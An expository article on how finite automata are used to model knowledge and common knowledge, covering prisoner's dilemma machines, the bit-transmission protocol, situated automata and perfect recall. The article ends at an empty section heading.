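# Players as finite automata in the analysis of knowledge and common knowledge

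## Automata, local states and what it means for a machine to know

A finite automaton is a machine that is always in one of a fixed, finite number of internal states. Its current state determines what it does, and that state together with the next input determines the next state. Computer scientists describe processors and communication protocols in this way. In the 1980s, economists began using automata to model players with bounded memory, who play the same game many times and cannot base each move on the full record of play. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, credit the first economic models of this kind to Neyman (1985) and to Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986).

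In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge that philosophers began in the 1950s and 1960s, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation consistent with the agent's information. An automaton's only information is its current state, so the definition gives exact answers about what it knows, and one can often work them out by hand.

A group has common knowledge of a fact if everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, illustrate the need for the extra levels with traffic lights. A driver who knows that red means stop will still not feel safe at a green light unless she knows that the other drivers know it too. Game theorists routinely assume common knowledge of the rules of a game. Even small automata can have common knowledge, although its definition has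 infinitely many levels and an automaton has only finitely many states.

### The machine and the game

The automaton that economists use is the Moore machine. Rubinstein defines one, for a player in a two-player game, by four parts:

- a finite set Q of states;
- a starting state, which belongs to Q;
- an output function λ, which assigns to each state the move that the player makes while the machine is in it;
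- a transition function μ, which gives the next state from the present state and the opponent's move.

The machine's only input is the opponent's move. Its own move needs no separate entry because its state already determines it. The machine can track the round number only if the designer encodes it in the states, because a machine in state q responds identically to whatever comes next, whether it is in round 3 or round 3,000.

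The game throughout is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose simultaneously whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player plays D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does (3 rather than 2 if the opponent cooperates, 0 rather than −1 if the opponent defects). In a single round, both players therefore defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. In the repeated game, the same two players play infinitely many rounds, learn each other's move after every round, and care about their long-run average payoff.

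Two strategies for the repeated game appear often in this literature. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The grim strategy cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. A machine with two states can play either strategy, and the states can be named after the moves they produce.

| Machine | State | Move | Next state if opponent plays C | Next state if opponent plays D |
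|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | C state (start) | C | C state | D state |
| Tit for tat | D state | D | C state | D state |
| Grim | C state (start) | C | C state | D state |
| Grim | D state | D | D state | D state |

Tit for tat and grim differ in only one transition, the one from state D when the opponent cooperates. If an opponent plays C, D, C, C, D in the first five rounds, tit for tat plays C, C, D, C, C and grim plays C, C, D, D, D.

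Rubinstein's other examples include a machine with a single state that always cooperates, and one that cooperates until the opponent defects, punishes for exactly three rounds whatever happens meanwhile, and then returns to cooperating. The second machine needs at least four states, one for cooperating and one for each round of punishment.

When two machines play each other, their tables determine the whole sequence of play. If one has m states and the other n, there are only m × n pairs of states, so some pair must recur within m × n + 1 rounds, and play cycles from then on.

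"The player" can mean the chooser, who picks the machine and can compare machines and work out best replies, or the automaton, which only passes from state to state. The chooser may know a great deal that the automaton does not, such as why the machine has the states it has. Rubinstein conceded that describing a player as a machine is somewhat artificial, but he preferred analysing such a model of limited rationality to waiting for a satisfactory one.

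### Runs, points and the knowledge operator

What a machine knows depends on both its transition table and the situations in which it might find itself. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, describe these situations with global states. A global state consists of the state of the environment and the local state of every agent, where an agent's local state is all the information available to it. An automaton's local state is the state it is in. The environment can include anything else that matters, such as the record of past moves.

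A run is one complete possible history, with a global state for each moment from the beginning onwards. A point is a run together with a time in it. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, identify a system with the set of all its possible runs. Whether clocks agree, whether messages can get lost and which opponents might appear are therefore all facts about which runs belong to the set.

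An event is a set of points. For example, "the opponent defected last round" is the set of all points at which the opponent played D one round earlier in the same run. Because a point fixes its entire run, including future rounds, "the opponent will never defect again" is also an event.

An agent cannot distinguish two points if its local state is the same at both. This divides the points into cells, one for each state of an automaton. The cell for state q contains every point, in any run and at any time, at which the machine is in q. Earlier economic models usually assumed that every player knows the date, so no cell contained points from different times. Gonczarowski and Moses drop that assumption. It is hard to keep for automata, because if a machine is in the same state in rounds 3 and 300, both rounds fall in one cell.

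The knowledge operator K maps an event φ to the event K(φ) that the agent knows φ. K(φ) is the union of the agent's cells that lie wholly inside φ, so an automaton in state q knows φ if φ holds at every point where the automaton is in q.

This sense of "know" is deliberately thin. In the 1986 paper, Fagin and colleagues call it external because a designer ascribes the knowledge when reasoning about the system, and the machine need not be able to answer any question about it. They contrast it with an older approach in artificial intelligence that ascribes knowledge based on what a machine has stored in its data structures. Halpern and Moses do not regard any single definition as the right one for all purposes. The external definition matches the way engineers already talk, as when they say that a sender that has received an acknowledgement knows the message arrived.

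Because K is defined through cells, it has five properties for any events φ and ψ. Logicians call the set S5, after the system of modal logic that has them.

- What an agent knows is true: K(φ) lies inside φ.
- An agent knows whatever follows from what it knows: if it knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ.
- An agent knows whatever holds at every point of the system.
- If an agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ.
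- If an agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not know φ.

The first property holds because every point lies in its own cell. The last two hold because all points in the cell of q have the same cell, so whether that cell lies inside φ does not depend on which of its points we start from.

Some of these properties are implausible for people. The 1995 book by Fagin and colleagues reports that philosophers have argued strongly against the last one in particular, and the second and third imply that an agent reasons perfectly. On this definition a two-state machine knows every theorem of arithmetic, because a theorem holds at every point. The properties are harmless when an outside observer applies them to automata, as long as the observer remembers that they describe the information a state carries, whether or not anything in the machine could extract it.

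### The same machine among different runs

Suppose the opponent may play anything, so that the system contains a run for every infinite sequence of C's and D's. Then tit for tat is in its D state at exactly those points where the opponent defected last round. In that state the machine therefore knows that the opponent defected last round. It knows nothing about earlier rounds, since any earlier sequence of moves could have preceded that defection. In its C state, the machine knows that either this is the first round or the opponent cooperated last round, but it cannot tell which.

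Grim's D state knows that the opponent defected at some round, but not when, how often, or what the opponent's most recent move was. Its C state knows that the opponent has cooperated in every round so far, however many there have been. So neither grim nor tit for tat always knows more than the other. Tit for tat always knows the opponent's last move once there has been one, and never knows the whole past after the second round, while whether grim knows either depends on its state.

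In the four-state machine that punishes for three rounds, the three punishing states know, respectively, that the opponent defected one, two and three rounds ago. The second and third have no information about the opponent's last move, because the machine ignores moves while it is punishing. Once back in its cooperating state, the machine cannot tell whether it has just finished punishing or has been cooperating for many rounds.

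All of this rested on an opponent who might do anything. Change the runs and the same table yields different knowledge:

- Let the opponent be one who defects in round 5 or never, and cooperates otherwise. Tit for tat is then in its D state in round 6 of one run and at no other point. A two-state machine without a clock knows, in that state, that it is round 6.
- Let the opponent always cooperate or always defect. Tit for tat's D state now knows that the opponent has defected in every round and always will.
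- Let the opponent be the grim machine. Only one run remains, in which both cooperate for ever. Tit for tat's C state knows the entire future of the game but has no idea what round it is. Its D state never occurs, and the definition gives nothing useful there, since an empty cell lies inside every event.

What an automaton such as tit for tat knows in a game is defined only relative to a set of runs, which the modeller must choose. For repeated games there are two obvious choices. The first is the single run that the two chosen machines generate. It suits the study of equilibrium, where each player choosing a machine takes the other's as given, but it makes the machines look extremely well informed because the model contains nothing else that could happen. The second is the set of runs against every conceivable opponent, which is better for asking what a machine has learned from the play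 itself. The modeller can also choose a set between these two.

### Local events

An event is local to an agent if the agent knows that it is occurring whenever it occurs, that is, if K(φ) = φ. The computer scientist Ron van der Meyden puts the same idea in terms of propositions, which are local to an agent if their truth value never differs between global states that the agent cannot tell apart. In his notation for programs, an agent may test only local propositions before it acts, because its action can depend only on its local state.

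For an automaton, the local events are exactly those of the form "the machine is in one of the states in S", where S is a set of its local states. Each cell lies wholly inside or wholly outside such an event, so the machine knows the event whenever it occurs. Conversely, Gonczarowski and Moses note that a local event is always a union of cells, and each cell of an automaton belongs to one state, so every local event corresponds to a set of states. A machine with m states therefore has at most 2^m local events. It has fewer if some states never occur, since sets that differ only in those states define the same event. Tit for tat has four local events: the event that never happens, being in the C state, being in the D state, and the event that always happens. The four-state punisher has sixteen.

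This limits what the machine can know, because K(φ) is a local event for every φ. There are infinitely many facts about a repeated game, but for tit for tat they fall into four kinds: those it always knows, those it never knows, those it knows only in the C state and those it knows only in the D state. By contrast, the local state of an agent with perfect recall records everything the agent has observed. Against an unrestricted opponent, such an agent distinguishes 1,024 histories of the opponent's moves after ten rounds, and the number doubles with each further round.

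### Common knowledge, three ways

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge" in 1969, and Robert Aumann brought the idea into economics in 1976, defining it in terms of partitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) compares several accounts and shows that the main formal ones coincide for knowledge with the S5 properties. Three of these accounts are useful for automata.

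Let E(φ) be the event that everyone knows φ, which is the intersection of K(φ) over all agents. The event φ is common knowledge at a state if E(φ), E(E(φ)), E(E(E(φ))) and all further repetitions hold there.

Common knowledge of φ is the largest event that is contained in φ and local to every agent.

A point is reachable from x if a chain of steps links the two, where each step joins two points that some agent cannot tell apart. A statement φ is common knowledge at x if it holds at every point reachable from x.

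The endless list holds at exactly the points in the largest event inside φ that is local to every agent. By the definition of K, everyone knows φ at x exactly when φ holds at every point one step from x. Everyone knows that everyone knows φ when φ holds at every point up to two steps away, and so on, so the endless list holds at x exactly when φ holds at every point reachable from x. The set of all such x is local to every agent, because if some agent cannot tell y from x, the same points are reachable from both. It is also the largest such event inside φ, because any event that is local to everyone and contains x must contain every point reachable from x, so if that event lies inside φ, x is already in the set.

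For two automata, common knowledge can be determined from a graph. Its nodes are the states of both machines, and an edge joins a state of one machine to a state of the other if the machines are in those states at the same moment in some run. A fact is common knowledge at a point if it holds at every point whose pair of states lies in the same connected component as the pair at that point.

For example, tit for tat, with states C and D, might play against a second player who runs one of two machines. The first machine always cooperates and has a single state, c. The second always defects but has two states, d1 for round 1 and d2 for all later rounds. If the second player cooperates, the pair of states is (C, c) in every round. If the second player defects, the pair is (C, d1) in round 1 and (D, d2) from round 2 on. In the drawing, C has lines to c and d1, while D has a line only to d2, so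 D and d2 form a separate component.

From round 2 of the defecting run onwards, the two machines have common knowledge that the second player always defects, though one has two states and the other three. Each level of "I know that you know that I know" is a fact about which points the machines can tell apart, so neither machine needs extra memory to store it.

The drawing cannot have more connected pieces than the smaller machine has states in use. If one machine has only one state, the drawing is a single connected piece, and the players have common knowledge only of facts that hold at every point of the system.

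### What merging states does, and what a limit on states does

Merging the defecting machine's states d1 and d2 into one state d gives a one-state machine that always defects, and no move in any run changes. Tit for tat still knows in state D that the second player always defects, but this is no longer common knowledge in round 2 or in round 50. In state d, the second player cannot tell round 50 from round 1. In round 1, tit for tat is in state C and cannot tell that point from one in the run where the second player cooperates. Common knowledge fails because these two steps lead from a run where the second player defects to one where it cooperates.

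The loss is an instance of a general rule. Merging an agent's local states while the runs stay fixed enlarges the agent's cells, or coarsens its partition in the terms of the 1995 book by Fagin and colleagues. If the agent knows φ in the merged state, then φ holds throughout the merged cell, and hence throughout each original cell, so the agent already knew φ in each original state. Merging also keeps every old link between points and can add new ones, so the set of points reachable from x can only stay the same or grow, and common knowledge can only stay the same or shrink.

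The rule applies to a fixed event φ, such as a fact about moves. It can fail for facts about what the merged machine does not know, because merging changes the points at which those facts hold. Before the merger, the defector in state d2 knew that the first round was over. After it, the second player does not know this in any state, and that ignorance is now common knowledge, which it was not before.

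The rule does not imply that players with fewer states end up with less knowledge or less common knowledge, because it holds the runs fixed and a limit on states usually changes them. Merging two states leaves the play unchanged only if both produce the same move and lead to equivalent states. A player limited to one state, for example, cannot play tit for tat and must either always cooperate or always defect.

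Against an opponent who may play anything, tit for tat's D state knows the opponent's last move and has no information about the next one. If the opponent is limited to one-state machines, only two runs remain, one with a cooperator and one with a defector. The D state then knows the opponent's machine, all the opponent's future moves and tit for tat's own long-run average payoff, which is 0. The C state still cannot tell the two opponents apart in any round, because tit for tat is in C in every round against the cooperator and in the first round against the defector. It is also common knowledge from the first round that the opponent will make the same move throughout. Removing runs shrinks cells and breaks chains between points, which is the opposite of what merging does.

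A limit on states can do both things at once. It can also lead whoever chooses the machines to pick different ones, producing runs that would not otherwise have occurred. Which effect is stronger depends on the game and on who chooses the machines.

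## The bit-transmission protocol: knowledge read off a few local states

Fagin and colleagues return throughout their 1995 book to the bit-transmission problem, a system of two machines small enough that a reader can work out every state of knowledge by hand. A sender starts with one bit and has to get it to a receiver over a line that may lose any message in either direction. A message that gets through arrives within the same round. The sender transmits the bit in every round until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver stays silent until the bit arrives, then sends an acknowledgement in every round from the next one on.

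The sender has four local states. In S0 and S1 it holds the bit but has received no acknowledgement, and in S0-ack and S1-ack it has received one. The receiver has three local states: blank, R0 and R1. These states don't record how many times the sender transmits or how many copies reach the receiver. Fagin and colleagues wanted the local states to hold just enough for the analysis, and they put the full record of who sent what in each round into the environment's state, which neither machine can access. They describe such modelling choices as more of an art than a science.

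If we leave that record out, a global state is a pair of local states, and only six of the twelve conceivable pairs ever occur.

| Global state | Sender | Receiver | Receiver has the bit | Sender knows that it does | Receiver knows that the sender knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S0-ack | R0 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | S0 | R0 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | S0 | blank | no | no | no |
| 4 | S1 | blank | no | no | no |
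| 5 | S1 | R1 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | S1-ack | R1 | yes | yes | no |

If the bit is 0, a run starts in global state 3 and may pass to 2 and then to 1. It can stay in any of them for any number of rounds, because the line may lose every message. If the bit is 1, the run starts in 4 and may pass to 5 and then to 6 in the same way. Any two consecutive global states are indistinguishable to one of the machines, which has the same local state in both: R0 in 1 and 2, S0 in 2 and 3, blank in 3 and 4, and so on up to R1 in 5 and 6.

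### Who knows what

In R0 the receiver knows that the bit is 0, because R0 occurs only in global states 1 and 2 and the bit is 0 in both. In S0 the sender does not know whether the receiver has the bit, since the global state could be 2 or 3. Once an acknowledgement arrives, the sender is in S0-ack. This local state occurs only in global state 1, where the receiver is in R0, so the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit.

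The receiver never knows that the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. The receiver is in R0 both in global state 1, where an acknowledgement has arrived, and in global state 2, where every acknowledgement so far has been lost. Once in R0, it never leaves. In S0-ack, the sender knows that an acknowledgement has arrived and that the receiver does not know this.

Even a receiver that recorded every message would never know that the sender had received an acknowledgement. It would notice when copies of the bit stopped coming, but the line might have lost them. It would, however, learn from each new copy that the sender had no acknowledgement when that round began. The three-state receiver never knows this, because it does not change state when a second copy arrives.

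How much a process knows depends on what counts as its information. Katz and Taubenfeld, in *What Processes Know*, compare four choices: the program text alone, or the text plus the process's place in its program, its current state, or its full history. In their example, one process sets a variable x to 1 or 2 and sends it to a second process, which has set y to 1, 2 or 3 and sends back the sum. The first process then stores the sum in x, overwriting the old value. Suppose it chose x = 1 and the sum is 3. From the program text alone, we cannot tell whether y even has a value yet. If we also know that the first process has received its reply, we know that y is 1, 2 or 3. Its current state, x = 3, rules out y = 3. Its full history includes the original choice of x = 1, so y must be 2. Of these choices, only the current state fits an automaton, which keeps no record of the values it has overwritten.

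### "Everyone knows", applied again and again

Let φ be the fact that the receiver has the bit. It holds in global states 1, 2, 5 and 6. The receiver knows φ in all four, but the sender knows it only in 1 and 6, so E(φ), the event that everyone knows φ, consists of 1 and 6. For E(E(φ)) to hold, the receiver would have to know that the global state is 1 or 6. But in R0 the receiver can't rule out 2, and in R1 it can't rule out 5, so E(E(φ)) is empty.

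Knowledge of the bit's value goes one level deeper. "The bit is 0" holds in global states 1, 2 and 3. Everyone knows it in 1 and 2, everyone knows that everyone knows it only in 1, and the next level holds in no state. The numbering makes these results quick to check, because a fact is known to depth k in a global state exactly when it holds in every global state within k places of it.

An extra message can add a level of knowledge. Suppose the sender, once it is in S0-ack, starts to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and the receiver moves to a new state R0-ack when it hears this. This adds a global state with S0-ack and R0-ack beyond 1, and a mirror image beyond 6. In both, everyone knows that everyone knows that the receiver has the bit. No global state reaches the next level, and now the sender can never safely stop, because it cannot learn that its new message arrived. Fagin and colleagues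 remark that the extra message only pushes the problem up a level. The receiver also needs two more local states, one for each value of the bit.

In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses prove that no such extension can succeed. If a line may at any point start losing every message, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge then had no message got through. They use the result to explain why two generals can never arrange to attack together if they communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The theorem covers agents that remember everything they have seen, so giving the sender and receiver more states would not let them reach common knowledge.

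Now suppose the line is reliable, so that every message arrives. The sender's four states are S0 and S1 before it sends the bit, and S0-sent and S1-sent afterwards. After one round with bit 0, the sender is in S0-sent and the receiver is in R0. Each of these local states occurs only with the other, so no chain of steps leads from there to a point where the bit is 1 or the receiver is blank. The two machines therefore have common knowledge of the bit after a single message, with the same numbers of local states as before, four for the sender and three for the receiver.

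### Why finitely many states give finitely many levels

For the two machines on the unreliable line, applying "everyone knows" repeatedly soon stopped changing the result. This happens for every fact and every group of finite automata.

Suppose a system has any number of agents, each with finitely many local states. A combination is the list of the agents' local states at a point, and N is the number of combinations that occur. E(φ) means that everyone knows φ, E²(φ) means E(E(φ)), and so on. Whether an agent knows φ depends only on its local state, so whether everyone knows φ depends only on the combination, even if φ is about the distant future. Each of E(φ), E²(φ), and so on therefore corresponds to a set of at most N combinations. Since whatever everyone knows is true, each set is contained in the one before.

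If two successive levels are equal, all later levels equal them too, because each comes from the previous one by the same operation. If two successive levels differ, at least one combination has dropped out. If E(φ) contains all N combinations, none ever drops out. Otherwise it contains at most N − 1, so the levels can shrink at most N − 1 more times, the last by level N. In both cases Eᴺ(φ) equals every later level, so it is the event that φ is common knowledge, and mutual knowledge to depth N implies common knowledge.

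For two machines with m and n local states, at least three in all, m + n − 2 levels of "everyone knows" are enough for common knowledge. Suppose φ is not common knowledge at a point x. Then some chain of steps leads from x to a point y where φ is false, and we can choose the shortest such chain. Each step passes through a local state that some agent has at both ends of the step.

- No local state serves for two steps, since one could then jump straight from the start of the earlier step to the end of the later one.
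- At x each machine is in some local state. The first step uses one of these two, and no later step uses the other, because the chain could have started there and saved a step. In the same way, one of the two local states at y goes unused.
- If the chain has more than one step, the unused local state at x differs from the unused one at y. Otherwise a single step would join x to y.

So the chain has at most m + n − 2 steps. For the sender and receiver the bound is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, and the statement "the sender has not received an acknowledgement of a 1" needs all five levels. It is false only in global state 6. In global state 1 it is known to depth four but not to depth five, so it is not common knowledge.

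The argument also yields a program that decides where a fact is common knowledge:

1. List the combinations that occur. Start with the initial ones and add whatever one more round can lead to, until nothing new turns up.
2. Strike out every combination at which φ can be false.
3. Strike out every combination in which some agent has the same local state as it has in one already struck out. Repeat until nothing changes.

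The fact φ is common knowledge in the global states that remain. For "the receiver has the bit", step 2 removes global states 3 and 4, and step 3 removes 2 and 5, then 1 and 6. Each global state is removed at most once, so the work in step 3 grows only in proportion to the length of the list. Step 1 relies on a simple environment, and here the only outside influence is whether each message gets through. If φ is about the future, step 2 needs a separate check of what can happen from each global state onwards.

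Having finitely many local states rules out an endless series of different levels of knowledge, but it does not make common knowledge easy to attain. In the bit-transmission problem, a fact that fails anywhere in the system is never common knowledge. If two machines know a fact to depth k and it is still not common knowledge, then any chain to a point where it is false has at least k + 1 steps, and the machines have at least k + 3 local states between them. An endless hierarchy therefore needs an unlimited supply of states, such as an unbounded counter or a full memory of the past would provide.

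### Programs with the word "know" in them

Protocol designers had always reasoned informally about what one processor knows about another. Halpern and Moses complained in 1990 that formal proofs left knowledge out and buried the intuitive argument in combinatorics. The bit-transmission protocol shows how reasoning about knowledge helps a designer. Fagin and colleagues point out that if the sender stops before it knows that the receiver knows the bit, the receiver may never get it. Suppose the sender stops in a state in which it lacks this knowledge. Then in some possible run, the sender is in the same state while the receiver still lacks the bit. The sender's behaviour depends only on its state, so it stops there too, and a receiver without the bit sends nothing that could restart it.

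*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2003) gives the sender's rule in two forms. In an ordinary program, the sender does nothing if it has received an acknowledgement and otherwise sends the bit. In a knowledge-based program, the sender does nothing if it knows that the receiver has the bit and otherwise sends it. The second form leaves open how the sender finds out, so it suits different kinds of communication lines. If every message arrives within the round, the sender can stop after one transmission, without an acknowledgement. To do so, it needs a state that records the transmission. S0 does not record it, because the sender is in S0 both before and after the first message goes out.

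Such programs can go wrong because what a machine knows depends on the set of runs, which in turn depends on the program. On a line where delivery is certain but slow, it seems wasteful to keep sending until the bit has arrived, so suppose the sender follows the rule "send unless you know that the receiver will eventually have the bit". If the sender sends under this rule, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it should not have sent. If it never sends, the bit never arrives, so it should have sent. No ordinary program can satisfy the rule. Halpern and Moses report that the rule stood for several months in a draft of the 1995 book before anyone noticed the problem. They fix it by letting the sender stop if it believes that the receiver would get the bit even if no further messages were sent.

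### Situated automata

The sender stores no sentences and draws no inferences, yet a designer can say exactly what it knows. This appealed to people who built robots in the 1980s. In mainstream artificial intelligence at the time, a robot's beliefs were formulas in a database, and an inference program derived new ones from them. In *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) argue that this often takes too much computation for a machine that has to respond continuously and quickly, since it must derive facts while also updating the database as the world changes.

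Stanley Rosenschein had already set out an alternative, the theory of situated automata, in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985). The theory treats knowledge as a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment over time. An analyst uses logic to describe that relation, but the machine does not have to contain any of that logic.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, point out that a definition based on this correlation has all the S5 properties without any stored formulas. They also apply it to the parts of a machine, treating gates and delays as agents in a group. An AND gate whose output is 1 knows that both of its inputs are 1, while one whose output is 0 knows only that at least one input is 0. A delay element, which outputs its input from one tick earlier, knows that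 earlier input but nothing about the present one. The designer can then trace information through the circuit component by component.

In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's 1990 report, the inference happens when the programmer builds the machine. The programmer gives a compiler called Ruler a set of rules for how the world behaves and the conditions that the machine should track. Ruler does the deduction and produces a circuit, which updates its state in constant time at each clock tick so that the state continues to match the conditions.

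They tried the principles and tools on real robots, with mixed results. Using the theory to analyse existing machine-vision algorithms helped them understand the logic of those algorithms, but they did not find a way to compile descriptions of the world into circuits that recognise objects. Probability caused a different difficulty. If a fact holds whenever one component is in a certain state, it also holds whenever the whole machine is in a state that includes that one, so a designer can establish knowledge part by part. High probability does not carry over in this way, because a condition may be very likely given the state of one component and unlikely given the states of the others. They therefore asked the designer to supply bounds on the probabilities, given only partial information about the machine's state.

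### A machine that cannot say what it knows

Many people will feel that this is not knowledge, because someone who knows a thing can normally say so and the sender in S0-ack cannot. The S5 properties also make the sender logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of what it knows, although it has no means of deriving any of them. Seel (1991), in *The 'Logical Omniscience' of Reactive Systems*, considers machines that react by fast mechanisms instead of manipulating formulas. He finds that what they know can still be described formally, but that the problem of omniscience returns in a different form.

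The usual reply to the problem of logical omniscience, which Fagin and colleagues give, is that the designer ascribes knowledge to the machine, so the machine doesn't have to do any reasoning. If φ holds at every point where the sender is in S0-ack, and φ implies ψ, then ψ holds at all those points too. The designer infers from "the receiver has the bit" that further copies are useless, and so gives the sender a state in which it sends nothing.

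The reply works well when the machine is small, because the designer can work out every relevant consequence in advance and build it into the transition table.

This definition of knowledge is less useful when the machine has to work something out. A machine whose state contains a large number knows, by this definition, the number's prime factors, because they are the same at every point where it is in that state, but it cannot be relied on to act on them. Fagin and colleagues say that a database answering queries has to compute what follows from the facts it holds. Halpern and Moses had already accepted in 1990 that a definition of knowledge must take computing power into account if it is meant to match what a processor can do. The same problem arises when players are modelled as Turing machines.

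Halpern points out in *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems* that game theorists use essentially the same notion of knowledge. They describe a player's information by sets of positions in the game that the player cannot tell apart, and the player knows whatever is true at every position in the current set. These players are therefore as logically omniscient as the sender, and the same question arises of whether the chooser or the automaton does the reasoning.

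## Alice, Bob and machines that forget

The sender and receiver in the bit-transmission problem never go back to a state they have left, so they never lose anything they have learned. Tit for tat returns to its C state when a defecting opponent starts cooperating again, and it then no longer knows that the opponent ever defected. Knowledge in both kinds of machine satisfies the S5 laws, because any knowledge defined by cells does. In *What Can Machines Know?* (1986, expanded in the *Journal of the ACM* in 1992), Fagin and colleagues asked whether S5 contains every law of this kind of knowledge. The answer depends partly on whether the agents forget.

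### A state of knowledge out of reach

They take up an example that Fagin had earlier analysed with Moshe Vardi. Alice and Bob are robots that first observe their surroundings and then talk. Messages are honest, and they arrive within the round or not at all. Let p be a fact that says everything relevant about the surroundings, such as "it is raining in San Francisco", and suppose it does not change during a run. Now consider this state of knowledge:

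- Alice does not know whether p is true.
- Alice knows two things about Bob: if p is true, he knows it, and if p is false, he does not know that it is false.

S5 permits this, but robots that remember everything cannot get into this state by observing and talking. Suppose Alice is in this state and p is false. Then neither robot knows that p is false. If Bob truthfully sends the message "I don't know p", Alice concludes that p is false, since Bob would have known p if it were true. The two have then discovered that p is false merely by talking, although neither had any information to that effect beforehand, which is impossible. So p must be true. The same argument applies at every point where Alice has the same local state, so p is true at all of them. Alice therefore knows p, which contradicts the assumption that she does not.

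The argument looks airtight, but Fagin and colleagues describe three situations in which Alice does reach the state.

In one example, p is the statement "the line between Alice and Bob is working". The line is working, and Alice's message "Hello" arrives. Bob now knows p, but Alice does not, because she cannot tell whether her message got through. She does know that if the line is down, Bob cannot tell a lost message from one she never sent. The proof fails because it lets Bob send "I don't know p" when p is false, but p is false only when the line is down, so that message would never reach Alice.

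Giving Bob a separate, reliable line back to Alice removes that obstacle. Let p now be just the claim that the line from Alice to Bob works. After the greeting Alice is in the same state of knowledge as before, and this time Bob's message would reach her. The assumption that talking only pools what the robots already know fails here, because neither robot knew whether the line worked before the greeting, and Bob learned that it did when the greeting arrived.

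In the remaining situation, the communication lines are unchanged, but Bob can forget. Alice knows that Bob never forgets that p is true but may forget that p is false. Suppose p is true and Bob knows it. He sends Alice "either I know p or I know that p is false", and then "I don't know that p is false". Alice can't tell whether Bob has known p all along or knew that p was false and has since forgotten.

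Fagin and colleagues remark that finite-state machines capture this easily. Four states for Bob and two for Alice suffice, and a single message is enough if Bob always forgets after one round that p is false.

| Bob's state | Bob can start here if | Message Bob sends | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | p is true | "I know whether p" | Yes, quiet |
| Yes, quiet | never | none | Yes, quiet |
| No | p is false | "I know whether p" | Blank |
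| Blank | p is true or false | none | Blank |

Alice starts in a waiting state and moves permanently to a second state, Heard, when the message arrives. In Heard she faces two possibilities. If p is true, Bob is in "Yes, quiet", which occurs only when p is true, so he knows p. If p is false, Bob is in Blank. He does not know there that p is false, because he would also be in Blank if he had never observed anything, and p could then be true. So Alice's state of knowledge is the one that the proof ruled out.

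### The law that forgetting breaks

The failures correspond to three conditions, which Fagin and colleagues make exact:

- **Perfect recall.** If an agent is in the same local state at two points, it has gone through the same sequence of local states on the way to both, ignoring immediate repetitions. The 1986 paper calls this cumulative knowledge.
- **The environment determines the initial states.** For each state of the environment there is a set of local states in which each agent may start, and every combination of these is possible. This excludes, for example, a set-up in which exactly one of two sensors can make a certain observation.
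- **Transitions are independent of the environment.** If two initial global states differ only in the environment, the agents' local states can go through the same sequence from either.

Under these conditions, if a group can rule out a state of the environment by pooling its members' information, some member can already rule it out alone. S5 lacks this law. The 1986 paper calls what a group would know by pooling its information implicit knowledge, and later work calls it distributed knowledge. For example, if Alice knows that Bob loves Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob does not love Carol, then together they know that Bob loves Susan. Charlie alone rules out Carol, and Alice alone rules out everyone except Carol and Susan.

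To see why the law holds, suppose that no agent can rule out the environment e. Then each agent's present local state also occurs at some point where the environment is e. By perfect recall, the agent started from the same local state there as it actually did, so that starting state is possible in e. Every combination is possible, so the agents' starting states can occur together. The agents can then go through the same transitions, because transitions do not depend on the environment. They could therefore all be in their present local states with the environment in e, so they cannot rule out e by pooling their information.

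The law solves Alice's puzzle without any messages. Suppose Alice considers a point possible where p is false. Neither robot knows there that p is false, so by the law there is a second point with the same two local states where p is true. Bob does not know p at the second point, since his local state also occurs where p is false. But Alice considers the second point possible too, and she knows that if p is true, Bob knows it, which is a contradiction. So she knows p.

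The law fails for the forgetful Bob. When Alice is in Heard and Bob is in Blank, their combined states imply that Bob started in No, so together they can rule out p, though neither can alone.

Fagin and colleagues prove that S5 plus the new law is complete for systems that meet all three conditions, which means that every statement true throughout all such systems follows from these axioms. If we drop any one condition, every state of knowledge that S5 allows occurs in some system, so S5 alone is complete. These theorems cover statements about knowledge and pooled knowledge, but not common knowledge or time.

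Many distributed systems suit a different assumption, that "the environment" is only the initial setting of the processors' own variables. If the agents also have perfect recall, their combined local states always determine the environment, so the group would know everything that is true if it pooled its information. S5 still remains complete for statements that do not mention pooled knowledge, because those statements are too weak to express this restriction.

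### Why remembering takes endless states

In *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi use the same definition of perfect recall and note that it requires an unbounded number of local states in general. An automaton that leaves a state and later returns to it has forgotten something, because it is in the same local state after two different sequences of states. A machine with m states and perfect recall can therefore change state at most m − 1 times in a run, after which it stays in the same state whatever happens.

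The sender in the bit-transmission problem passes this test because it changes state once, and grim passes too. The definition requires a machine to keep only what its states once recorded, so grim has perfect recall even though it never recorded how many times the opponent defected. A machine that must keep responding to new events forever cannot pass.

Always being able to tell the time is even more demanding, because an agent's local state must then be different at every moment, and no finite number of states is enough for an infinite run. Fagin and colleagues call the finite-state machine, in a sense, the canonical example of a machine that forgets. They add that bounded memory is the more realistic assumption, and that when an interaction is short enough, a machine may have room to store all of it.

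### Forgetting and common knowledge

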